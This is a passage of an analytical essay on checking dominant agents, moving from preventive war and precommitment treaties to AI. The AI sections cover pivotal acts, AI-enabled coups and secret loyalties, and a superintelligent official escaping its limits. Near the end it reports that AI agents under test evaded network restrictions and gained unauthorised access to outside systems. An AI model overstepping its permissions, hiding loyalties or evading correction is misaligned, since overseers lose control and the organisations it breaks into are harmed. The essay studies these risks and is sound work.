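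He also argues that even waiting would probably have led to fewer deaths. In his worst case, terrorists use Iraqi weapons against the US, which then fights a war of self-defence. His conclusion seems much less certain, because a biological attack could kill a very large number of people, and the war that followed would also end in an occupation with the same shortage of troops.

### Agreeing in advance to intervention

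By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had lost faith in the coalition of democracies. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they point out that elected leaders answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners whose country they invade. Russia and China would also see the coalition as a hostile alliance. Chinese participants at meetings about a similar plan had rejected it outright.

Under their new proposal, an elected government signs a contract allowing a group of other states, called guarantors, to send troops to its country if certain things happen. The contract might cover mass violence that the government can't control, or a military coup. It can't cover an elected government's gradual slide towards authoritarianism, because people would disagree too much about whether this had happened. The guarantors don't need the Security Council's permission, but the Council can cancel the contract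 at any time by a vote of nine of its fifteen members, with no veto. A legitimate government can also cancel it at any time, but officers who have just seized power can't.

A new democracy that doesn't trust its own army might sign because the prospect of foreign troops could deter a coup. A country recovering from ethnic conflict might sign to protect itself against renewed conflict. A country that fears a neighbour will invade on a humanitarian pretext might sign so that it can choose who intervenes.

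This proposal partly meets Kant's objection to unilateral force, because the guarantors would be acting on a standard that the target country had accepted, not just on their own choice. In the facility case, the owners might agree in advance that outsiders could shut the plant down if inspectors put the risk above 3%, which would prevent the agent from writing the standard to suit itself.

Owners with a safe laboratory might welcome the inspectors, but the people who most need watching, such as owners planning a massacre, are the least likely to sign. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that other countries could apply some pressure, for example by requiring a contract before they recognise a new state or admit it to a trade agreement.

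The contract also binds the weaker party much more tightly than the stronger one. Buchanan and Keohane worry that guarantors may fail to intervene when needed, but guarantors may also intervene and then stay. Under a treaty of 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of Cyprus, and each reserved the right to act alone to restore it. In July 1974 officers backed by the Greek junta overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkey invoked the treaty and invaded five days later. The coup arguably met the condition for acting, but Turkish troops never restored the constitution and still hold the north of the island. Buchanan and Keohane would require reviews before and after an intervention, which the 1960 treaty lacked. A review would have helped establish that Turkey had exceeded its mandate, but could not by itself have made Turkey leave.

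### Seven ways to make someone answer

Bodies other than courts and councils can also impose penalties. Grant and Keohane list seven forms of accountability that already operate in world politics. The last column of the table covers what would happen to each if the agent needed nothing from anyone.

| Form | Who imposes the cost | Example | Against an agent that needs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors | The UN Secretary-General disciplines staff | Works inside the agent, but stops at the top |
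| Supervisory | An overseeing body | States on the World Bank's board direct the Bank | Fails, because nobody gave the agent its power |
| Fiscal | Funders | Governments withhold UN dues | Fails, because the agent pays its own way |
| Legal | Courts | The International Criminal Court tries officials | Works only while the agent chooses to obey |
| Market | Investors and customers | Shoppers boycott a brand that uses sweatshops | Fails, because the agent needs no capital or sales |
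| Peer | Similar organisations | Campaign groups stop working with an unreliable one | Fails, because the agent needs no partners |
| Reputational | Anyone who pays attention | Other countries lose respect for the US | Works only if the agent cares |

Hierarchical accountability is easy to overrate. A dominant state can court-martial a pilot who bombs the wrong building, which protects people from rogue pilots but not from bombings its leaders ordered.

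Reputation is the most promising of the seven because it can restrain an agent that has no material needs. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* gives the example of US Supreme Court justices. They serve for life, nobody can cut their pay, and Congress can remove them only for serious misconduct. But they have to publish reasons for their decisions, which other judges and scholars criticize, and a devastating critique hurts a justice who wants to be thought a good lawyer.

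This depends on the justices sharing a profession with their critics and caring about its standards, and on the critics being safe. Stalin was formally answerable to the Supreme Soviet, but a member who questioned him would soon have been killed. Even a democracy may ignore foreign criticism if its own voters don't mind, as the US did in 2003. Fear of criticism can also stop an agent from doing something good. Grant and Keohane suspect that the World Bank, after years of being criticized for its big dams, will avoid building even useful ones. An agent that hated being despised might fail to act against a dangerous facility when it should.

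### Third parties who act for the weak

The people of Iraq had no way to punish the US, but a stronger third party might have done it for them. Rubenstein's *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007) calls this surrogate accountability. Normally, the people an actor owes something to impose the penalty themselves. The weak can't do this to the strong, and since inequality will persist, Rubenstein looks to surrogates as a second-best arrangement. The activists who campaigned against Nike in the 1990s over conditions in its suppliers' factories were doing something like this for workers in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic.

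Rubenstein thinks that surrogates provide some of the benefits of ordinary accountability but are usually inferior to it. One likely reason is that the workers in Vietnam can't sack the activists. Surrogates also make mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that a Shell installation in the North Sea contained 5,000 tons of oil. Its campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that the figure was much too high. An independent marine body later broadly confirmed Shell's own estimate. Without that body, the public would have had to choose between the claims of two interested parties.

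Surrogates can punish an actor only if they can hurt it, as shoppers can hurt Nike, and no surrogate can hurt a dominant agent. Surrogates could still interview survivors and publish their findings, as Khan and Gopal did in Iraq. But they would need protection while they worked, and the agent might be the only one able to provide it.

### Why a strong state would bind itself

All of the schemes for reviewing a strong state need that state's consent at some point. The US would have had to sign the contract, hand over the deposit and give up its veto over the review. Critics often treat this as a fatal flaw. According to Banta, Buchanan replies that strong states have good reasons to submit to review, because they want allies and want to be believed.

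Money is one reason for a powerful state to seek the Security Council's approval. The Council approved the Gulf War of 1991, and other countries paid about 80% of the cost. It did not approve the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and by early 2004 the US was paying more than 80% of the cost itself. The comparison exaggerates the value of approval, since in 1991 Iraq had just annexed Kuwait and rich neighbouring states had their own reasons to pay. But if approval accounts for even part of the difference, it saves a lot of money.

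Suppose that a war costs $100 billion and that approval would bring in $60 billion from other countries. In return, the state has to deposit $150 billion, all of which it loses if the review goes against it. If *S* is the money that approval brings in, *D* is the deposit and *p* is the chance of losing the review, the state gains by signing when

*pD* < *S*.

A government that sees a 10% chance of losing expects to forfeit $15 billion, so it signs. One that sees a 60% chance expects to forfeit $90 billion, so it stays away. The dividing line is 40%. This means that the decision to sign tells other countries something about the evidence before they have seen any of it, much as a long warranty tells a buyer something about a used car. (*The Preventive Use of Force* cites the economist George Akerlof's famous paper on used cars.)

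A government's willingness to sign shows only what it believes. A sincere government that wrongly put its chance of losing at 10% would also sign. The US might have been in this position in 2003, in which case the deposit would have compensated victims but not prevented the war.

A dominant agent doesn't need anyone's $60 billion, so *S* is zero and it has no financial reason to sign. It could also reach the deposit wherever it was kept. The threat of punishment failed for the same reason in the earlier model of deterrence.

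Strong states may also sign because the rules would bind their rivals. A government that expects to be the strongest for another ten years, but not another fifty, might accept reviews now so that others have to accept them later. A rising state that expects to be dominant in five years will instead want to put off signing until then. Other countries therefore have to ask while it still needs their money, troops or trade, which is also when it looks least dangerous and the request seems least urgent.

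Powerful states do sometimes accept outside judges in trade disputes. Grant and Keohane call the World Trade Organization the major exception to the rule that great powers don't let anyone supervise them. Its panels can rule against the US, and the winning country may then impose tariffs in retaliation. This works because many countries buy enough from one another for the tariffs to hurt. Although the US had agreed to be judged, it kept the power to block appointments to the organisation's appeals body. It later became unhappy with that body and used this power, and by December 2019 too few members were left to hear new cases.

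No state has signed a contract of the kind proposed in 2004, and the Security Council has no standing body to review preventive wars. The closest thing to precommitment is the African Union's founding treaty of 2000, which lets the Union intervene in a member country over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union threatened to send 5,000 troops to Burundi under this clause, but it dropped the plan the next month after Burundi's government objected.

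States have adopted a small part of the idea that those who block action should answer for it. Since April 2022, the UN General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, and invites that member to explain it. The member can decline, and the Assembly can't punish it for a bad explanation.

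## AI and the prospect of an agent that no one can check

In 2003 the United States was strong enough to ignore the Security Council, but it still needed soldiers, officials and money. Every ruler so far has depended on other people, and most have also had rivals. Many writers on AI think this could end. Some fear an enforcer that nobody could challenge, while others think such an enforcer may be the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

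### A world with one decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls matters such as taxes and territory. It might be a world government or a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human. Whoever makes a big enough breakthrough in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

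Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence, since it could also end with three or four large powers that never merge.

A singleton doesn't have to be a dominant agent. A democratic world republic would have no outside rivals, but voters could still remove its leaders and courts could still rule against them. The problem arises when nobody inside can overrule the leaders either.

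A singleton could solve problems that independent powers often can't, such as arms races. Its main drawback is that it might turn out badly. When a country adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, and surveillance might keep it in power forever. Locke's hope that the descendants of a conquered people would get another chance depends on conquerors eventually weakening.

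### The case for a dominant enforcer

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a much stronger reason to accept such an enforcer. Humanity was lucky that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. No government could remove all the glass and metal, and the secret would leak sooner or later.

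Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

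Deterrence wouldn't be enough in such a world. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment. Among 8 billion people, that is over 8,000 attackers. Persuading half of them to give up would help little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. With 8,000 attackers the chance of devastation is about 98%, and with 4,000 it is still about 90%.

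The remaining option is to catch people before they act. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, AI programs watch the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He also mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. At a 1% chance, 99 innocent people would be imprisoned for every real plotter. But if the city has a million residents, leaving one such suspect free would result in 10,000 expected deaths. Most people would probably accept these imprisonments after a few cities had been destroyed.

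Policing within countries also fails if even one country refuses to take part, so the world would need an authority that could compel governments. Bostrom observes that, for this purpose alone, a superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The authority might have to exist beforehand, because the warning could be as short as a few hours and governments can take far longer to act on a danger they recognize. The nuclear powers have agreed for decades that their weapons are dangerous, and they still have not disarmed.

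This is the best argument for accepting a dominant enforcer, because it requires only that the enforcer be better than losing a large part of humanity. Bostrom reaches no overall verdict, and acknowledges that a surveillance system built for emergencies could give a future tyrant everything he needed. As one precaution, he suggests designing the system so that it needs permission from several independent parties to operate. The economist Robin Hanson (2018, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

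Even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true, it supports giving someone the power to act quickly much more than it supports letting that party judge its own conduct. Suppose the enforcer overestimates the danger from each suspect by a factor of 100, and the people it locks up actually have a 0.01% chance of attempting an attack. It then imprisons about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. It would probably not notice the error, because no city would be destroyed and it could credit the imprisonments for that.

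Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to review than delay. If the enforcer explained why it had raided a laboratory, it might teach others how to build the weapon. This is a good reason to keep the explanation from the public, but a small panel of outsiders could still read it.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks that AI itself is the dangerous invention. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he predicts that two years after the leading developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, five others will be able to too, so the leader's caution would not be enough. If each of the five had an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 67%.

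Yudkowsky concludes that the leader must use its AI for a *pivotal act*, a single forceful action, like the strike in the facility case, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he wouldn't do this, and that the example slightly overstates the power required. But he denies that any gentle act, like the blockade in the facility case, would be enough, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop the other developers.

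Burning the chips once would also not be enough. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a later forum post, objects that people could build new ones. Preventing that would require permanent policing.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that one careless project could cause human extinction, but he does not think a careful developer should shut down the other projects by force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that a developer whose AI has alarming capabilities could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI.

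Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm. Staff move between companies, so rivals would hear of the plan and take more risks to get there first. The developer would also need employees who were willing to break into other people's systems, and those employees might turn on the developer. A review that began on the day of the act would leave out these harms, much as the moment-of-threat rule left out the officer's jump onto the car.

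Critch wants humanity to have ways of shutting down a runaway AI, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a second post from 2022, he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of these devices disables any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world. Critch thinks it would be safer for many states and companies to each build a part, which would be a pivotal process, because this can happen gradually and alarms people less. He admits the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that it will succeed.

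Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the plan sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vague. He asked how its operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked what "way more secure" meant, but didn't quite say that the plan couldn't work. Other commenters doubted that it would work, because a rogue AI might hack the software looking for it. One also asked whether a system based in the United States would fire on a rogue AI it believed was in China or Russia.

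False alarms could be a huge problem. Suppose the network watches a million large computers, ten of which are running rogue AIs. It detects all ten but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It then attacks about 1,010 computers, 99% of which are harmless. Whoever set the detector's threshold would in effect have judged all of those attacks in advance.

Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work doesn't make it less coercive, since a country that refused to join would face several powers instead of one. But sharing changes who judges whether force is necessary. In the unilateral version, the developer, or perhaps its AI, holds all four powers, from writing the standard to enforcing the result. It would be Kant's unilateral judge even if it meant well. In Critch's version, a state that controls an essential part of the network can refuse to use it. This could prevent a terrible mistake, but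 it could also block an urgent shutdown because one government was slow or had been bribed.

### Whether lawful force needs a judge

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Yudkowsky returned to the question of force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he argues that a well-run state's violence is predictable and avoidable, and comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Even if the law is unjust, people can stay safe by obeying it, for example by paying their taxes. They can't protect themselves from private violence this way, and Yudkowsky argues that such violence wouldn't stop AI anyway, because if someone ruined one company, the others would buy its chips.

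He wants a treaty that gathers the chips needed for the largest AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers would destroy it with conventional weapons. He would accept such a strike even against North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He also wants the powers to state the threat plainly in advance, because wars have started when leaders misread a warning.

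The essay mentions international supervision but no independent judge. Yet obeying the rules protects a country from attack only if the attackers can tell that it has obeyed. In 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons to give up, and the United States invaded anyway. Suppose the treaty powers suspect 100 sites, of which ten break the rules. If they identify nine of the ten but wrongly condemn 5% of the other 90, a third of their strikes will hit sites that complied. Each mistake also weakens the treaty, since complying no longer keeps a country safe.

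So Yudkowsky's own standard requires reliable fact-finding, preferably by inspectors who don't answer to the governments that launch the strikes. A clear rule would make their job easier, because recognising an enormous data centre is simpler than judging whether a government intends to start a war.

Force can also be predictable and avoidable without being reasonable. Tennessee's old law let police shoot fleeing suspects, so Edward Garner could have avoided being shot by staying on the ground. The Supreme Court still found that killing an unarmed burglar was unreasonable. Similarly, someone would have to ask whether a treaty power could have cut off a data centre's electricity instead of bombing it.

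A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected to identifying lawful force with the force of states. States can be capricious when officials make exceptions to their own rules, and the English Parliament justified its war against Charles I by pointing to norms the king had broken. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection by saying he is describing an ideal, well-functioning state.

The plans differ mainly in who can stop a mistake.

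| Plan | Who decides that force is needed | Who could stop a mistaken use |
|---|---|---|
| A superpower imposes order (Bostrom's possibility) | The superpower | Nobody outside it |
| A developer's pivotal act | The developer or its AI | Nobody, if the AI is strong enough |
| Critch's shared network | The states and companies that run it | Any participant whose part is essential |
| Yudkowsky's treaty | The treaty powers | A great power that the others need |

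Critch's and Yudkowsky's plans both require several strong powers. If one country or company gained a decisive lead in AI, it could keep the treaty in name while making all the decisions itself.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

A leader who faces no foreign rival still needs people at home, and those people can resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak illegal orders and workers can go on strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this dependence. A ruler who can replace all these people with AI no longer has to worry that they will resist.

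Open loyalty to a leader is one of the report's three risk factors. A government might build robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. A president could then order them to arrest the legislature, even if nobody intended a coup when the robots were built.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Years later the army might buy robots that passed every test but were waiting for his command. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

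Exclusive access to very capable AI is dangerous even if no army uses AI soldiers. A few executives or officials might be the only people with systems that can plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers better than any human. Part of this is already real. Yudkowsky wrote in an April 2026 essay that Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was already a state-level danger because it had found critical security flaws in every operating system and browser.

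A coup wouldn't require control of the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene.

Human refusal works partly because people decide separately. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 3% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 95%. If the plot instead uses 100 copies of one AI model that all respond alike, the chance is only 3%. Replacing the officers makes the plot much safer for its leader, even though each copy is no more obedient than an officer.

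However, an AI might also refuse more reliably than people do. Soldiers have carried out a great many atrocities, and if developers could train a model to refuse 99% of illegal orders, it would be a better safeguard than most armies have had. That is what the report wants them to do. Its main proposals fall into three groups:

- **Rules for AI systems.** AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.
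- **Technical enforcement.** Independent auditors should examine models and their training data for hidden loyalties. Developers should keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that others can tell if someone has altered it.
- **More people with power.** Several companies should supply military AI, and legislators, auditors and other outsiders should have access to capable systems of their own.

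Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a leader planning a coup could first remove some of the safeguards. But they think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that other powerful people would resist losing a safeguard that protects them. Such resistance seems plausible while those people still have some power, so the safeguards have to be in place early.

A harder problem is that an instruction to "follow the law" doesn't settle who decides what the law is. During the American boat strikes, the president's legal opinions have bound everyone in the executive branch. A robot trained to accept those opinions would have fired. One trained to reach its own conclusions might have refused, but then voters and courts would have to trust its judgement of the law. According to the report, people may be reluctant to do this.

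Its advice against combining all advanced AI development in one project also has a drawback. Competing developers may cut corners on safety to win, and this danger leads Yudkowsky to want a pivotal act or a treaty. A single project would reduce the rush, but the whole government would depend on one supplier, and only that supplier would have the expertise to check its systems.

### Rost's six conditions

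An AI official, such as one that checks whether countries obey an AI treaty, might seem less dangerous than an AI that serves a dictator. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether a superintelligent AI could hold even a limited public role. In his example, a constitution confines the AI to one area, humans can suspend or replace it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. He also assumes that the AI is trying to do its job.

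Rost then sets six conditions for acceptable authority and tests each on an existing institution before applying it to the AI.

| Condition | What it asks | Existing example | Result for a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept its reasons? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can a forum question and punish it? | Central banks | Fails for now, but better technology might help |
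| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but better technology might help |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
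| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The Roman example shows why corrigibility is difficult. The Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war in sixteen days and resigned at once. He lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him if he didn't, but a superintelligent AI would have to accept limits it could escape.

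The AI could also outgrow a limited role without rebelling. Legislators who saw it do well might vote to give it more work. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because the result was good. It could therefore become dominant through a series of decisions that each looked sensible.

Rost's most original point is that the conditions stop working as separate safeguards if the overseers can't understand the AI, because they then can't follow its reasons, assess its performance or contest its decisions properly. Even if a central bank is secretive about its reasoning, legislators can still question its leaders, see whether inflation is on target and replace the leaders if it isn't. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of abuses together miss only 0.8%, but if all three depend on the same understanding and fail in the same cases, they still miss 20%.

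### Whether outsiders have to understand the agent

One objection is that Rost chose a test that an AI beyond human understanding was bound to fail, because he takes his conditions from democratic theory, which assumes that people can understand those who govern them. Rost replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions and show which of the AI's failures might be fixable. This answers the charge that nothing could pass, but it doesn't show that someone who cares only about results should accept the conditions.

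Such a person could say that we judge many experts by their results. A patient can compare surgeons' survival rates without understanding surgery. On Raz's view, authority similarly requires a good track record, not an explanation everybody can follow. Rost takes this reply seriously but doubts it would work for a superintelligent AI. Such an AI would change the world in ways that make comparison difficult, and it might influence the measures people used to judge it.

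Preventive force is especially hard to judge by its results. We can see whether a surgeon's patients live or die, but once the agent has struck a facility, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. An agent might need superhuman ability to discover what the facility was making, yet still be able to direct inspectors to the right storeroom. Outsiders could also check whether it had offered an inspection or considered a blockade, and how many people it killed. They would find the probability estimate much harder to check.

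Other AI systems might be able to check the estimate. Rost suggests that several AIs with different goals could restrain one another, but leaves the idea for separate study. Forethought expects developers with similar capabilities to be able to monitor each other's systems. This would be a version of Hurwicz's circle of guards, with the same weakness that the AIs might collude. The AIs would also need to come from different developers, because AI models tend to favour their own answers.

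Human overseers would still have to decide which AI to believe, but they might not need to settle every disagreement. Suppose three independent AI reviewers put the facility's risk at 5%, 3% and 1%. Nobody can tell which is right, so the overseers use the average of 3%. At that risk, the strike saves an expected net 200 lives and the blockade 235, so they choose the blockade. If the true risk is 5%, the blockade saves only five fewer lives in expectation than the strike, and if it is 1%, the blockade saves 75 more. The overseers can make a sensible choice without understanding how the reviewers reached their estimates.

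Checking such an agent requires reviewers that are nearly as capable as the agent, and evidence not selected by the agent. If one developer is far ahead, nobody else has such a reviewer. The developer could lend out one of its own AIs, but Forethought points out that the AI doing the audit might have the same secret loyalty it was supposed to find.

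## AI developers and governments that certify their own conduct

No AI developer is yet far enough ahead to be beyond outside checks. The American government, their most powerful customer, can still lose in court. People can therefore still build checks on both, and several existing checks came under strain in 2026.

### Who decides what Claude may do in war

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The military's terms were looser than the public's, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop these limits and allow "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District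 of California, describes what followed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to give up the two limits. He argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier.

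On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to force it to comply. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

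Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". This is a good democratic argument, since voters can replace a president but not Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a vital product. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. If so, the worry was reasonable, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's permission.

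But the argument is a much stronger reason to find another supplier than to punish this one. Voters lose no control when a company declines to sell. The government can buy elsewhere, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Congress could also bind every supplier and officer by passing a law on autonomous weapons.

"All lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. For the boat strikes, the president's own lawyers decided this in a secret memo. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use may in practice be agreeing to any use its customer's lawyers approve.

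Anthropic's limits, which existed only in the contract, would also have been a weak check. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. Anthropic had written part of the standard, but the department had nearly all the facts, so Anthropic might have learned of a breach only from a leak.

### Two courts and two answers

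Anthropic sued in two courts because it was challenging designations under two laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* leaves open whether the company or the department should decide which military uses of Claude are safe, which she called a question of public policy and "not for this Court to answer". Everyone agreed that the department could stop using Claude. She had to decide whether the government had broken the law by going further, and thought it probably had.

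On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond, and had misused a law aimed at saboteurs. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government had stopped defending this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, which left its distrust of the company as its only remaining reason.

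The law also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth certified that the designation was necessary and wrote that there were no such measures. Lin found no discussion of any alternative in the government's records or in Hegseth's six identical letters to Congress, although the department had the obvious alternative of no longer using Claude.

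Lin also compared what officials said with what they did, much as the judges did in *Oil Platforms*. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to force it to keep supplying Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials don't usually do these things when they seriously expect a supplier to sabotage their weapons.

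The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says the majority considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology. In May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model a "fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

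The rulings don't formally conflict, because they apply different laws, but they show how much the outcome depends on a court's deference to the government. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but still wanted some concrete reason to expect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority left much more of the judgement to the secretary. Judges know less than the military about war, and in April the D.C. Circuit had reasonably hesitated to suspend the designation during an active conflict. But every advanced AI model is hard to predict. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the secretary can choose which supplier to exclude, and may choose one because it annoyed him.

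Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation stands. The government has also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides asked the appeals court in California to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

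Even a complete victory would protect only Anthropic's right to say no. No one asked either court whether any particular strike or search using Claude was reasonable, and the people struck or searched were not parties to the case.

### How developers vouch for their own safety

AI developers also judge themselves. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents. Typically, a company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests its new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. The same company writes the standard, tests its own models against it, and decides how to respond and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

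The frameworks are still useful because they make a company's promises public, so outsiders can compare them with what the company later does. But a company can rewrite its promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. Both changes have a serious argument behind them, since a company that stops alone may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But competition can then weaken the standard just when a company is most tempted to take risks.

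A company may also fail to notice what its own systems are doing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

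This can happen without anyone lying. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found, but it searched only after learning from a rival's embarrassment what to look for.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports. In one, it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) to be low as of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this claim on 20 October.

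METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The last criticism is the most serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you start 90% sure that the risk is low. If a company's methods yield a "low risk" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, that result raises your confidence only to about 92%. If the methods yielded that result in only 10% of high-risk cases, your confidence would rise to about 99%. METR's agreement is also a poor guide to next year's risk, because limited ability is the one protection that disappears as models improve.

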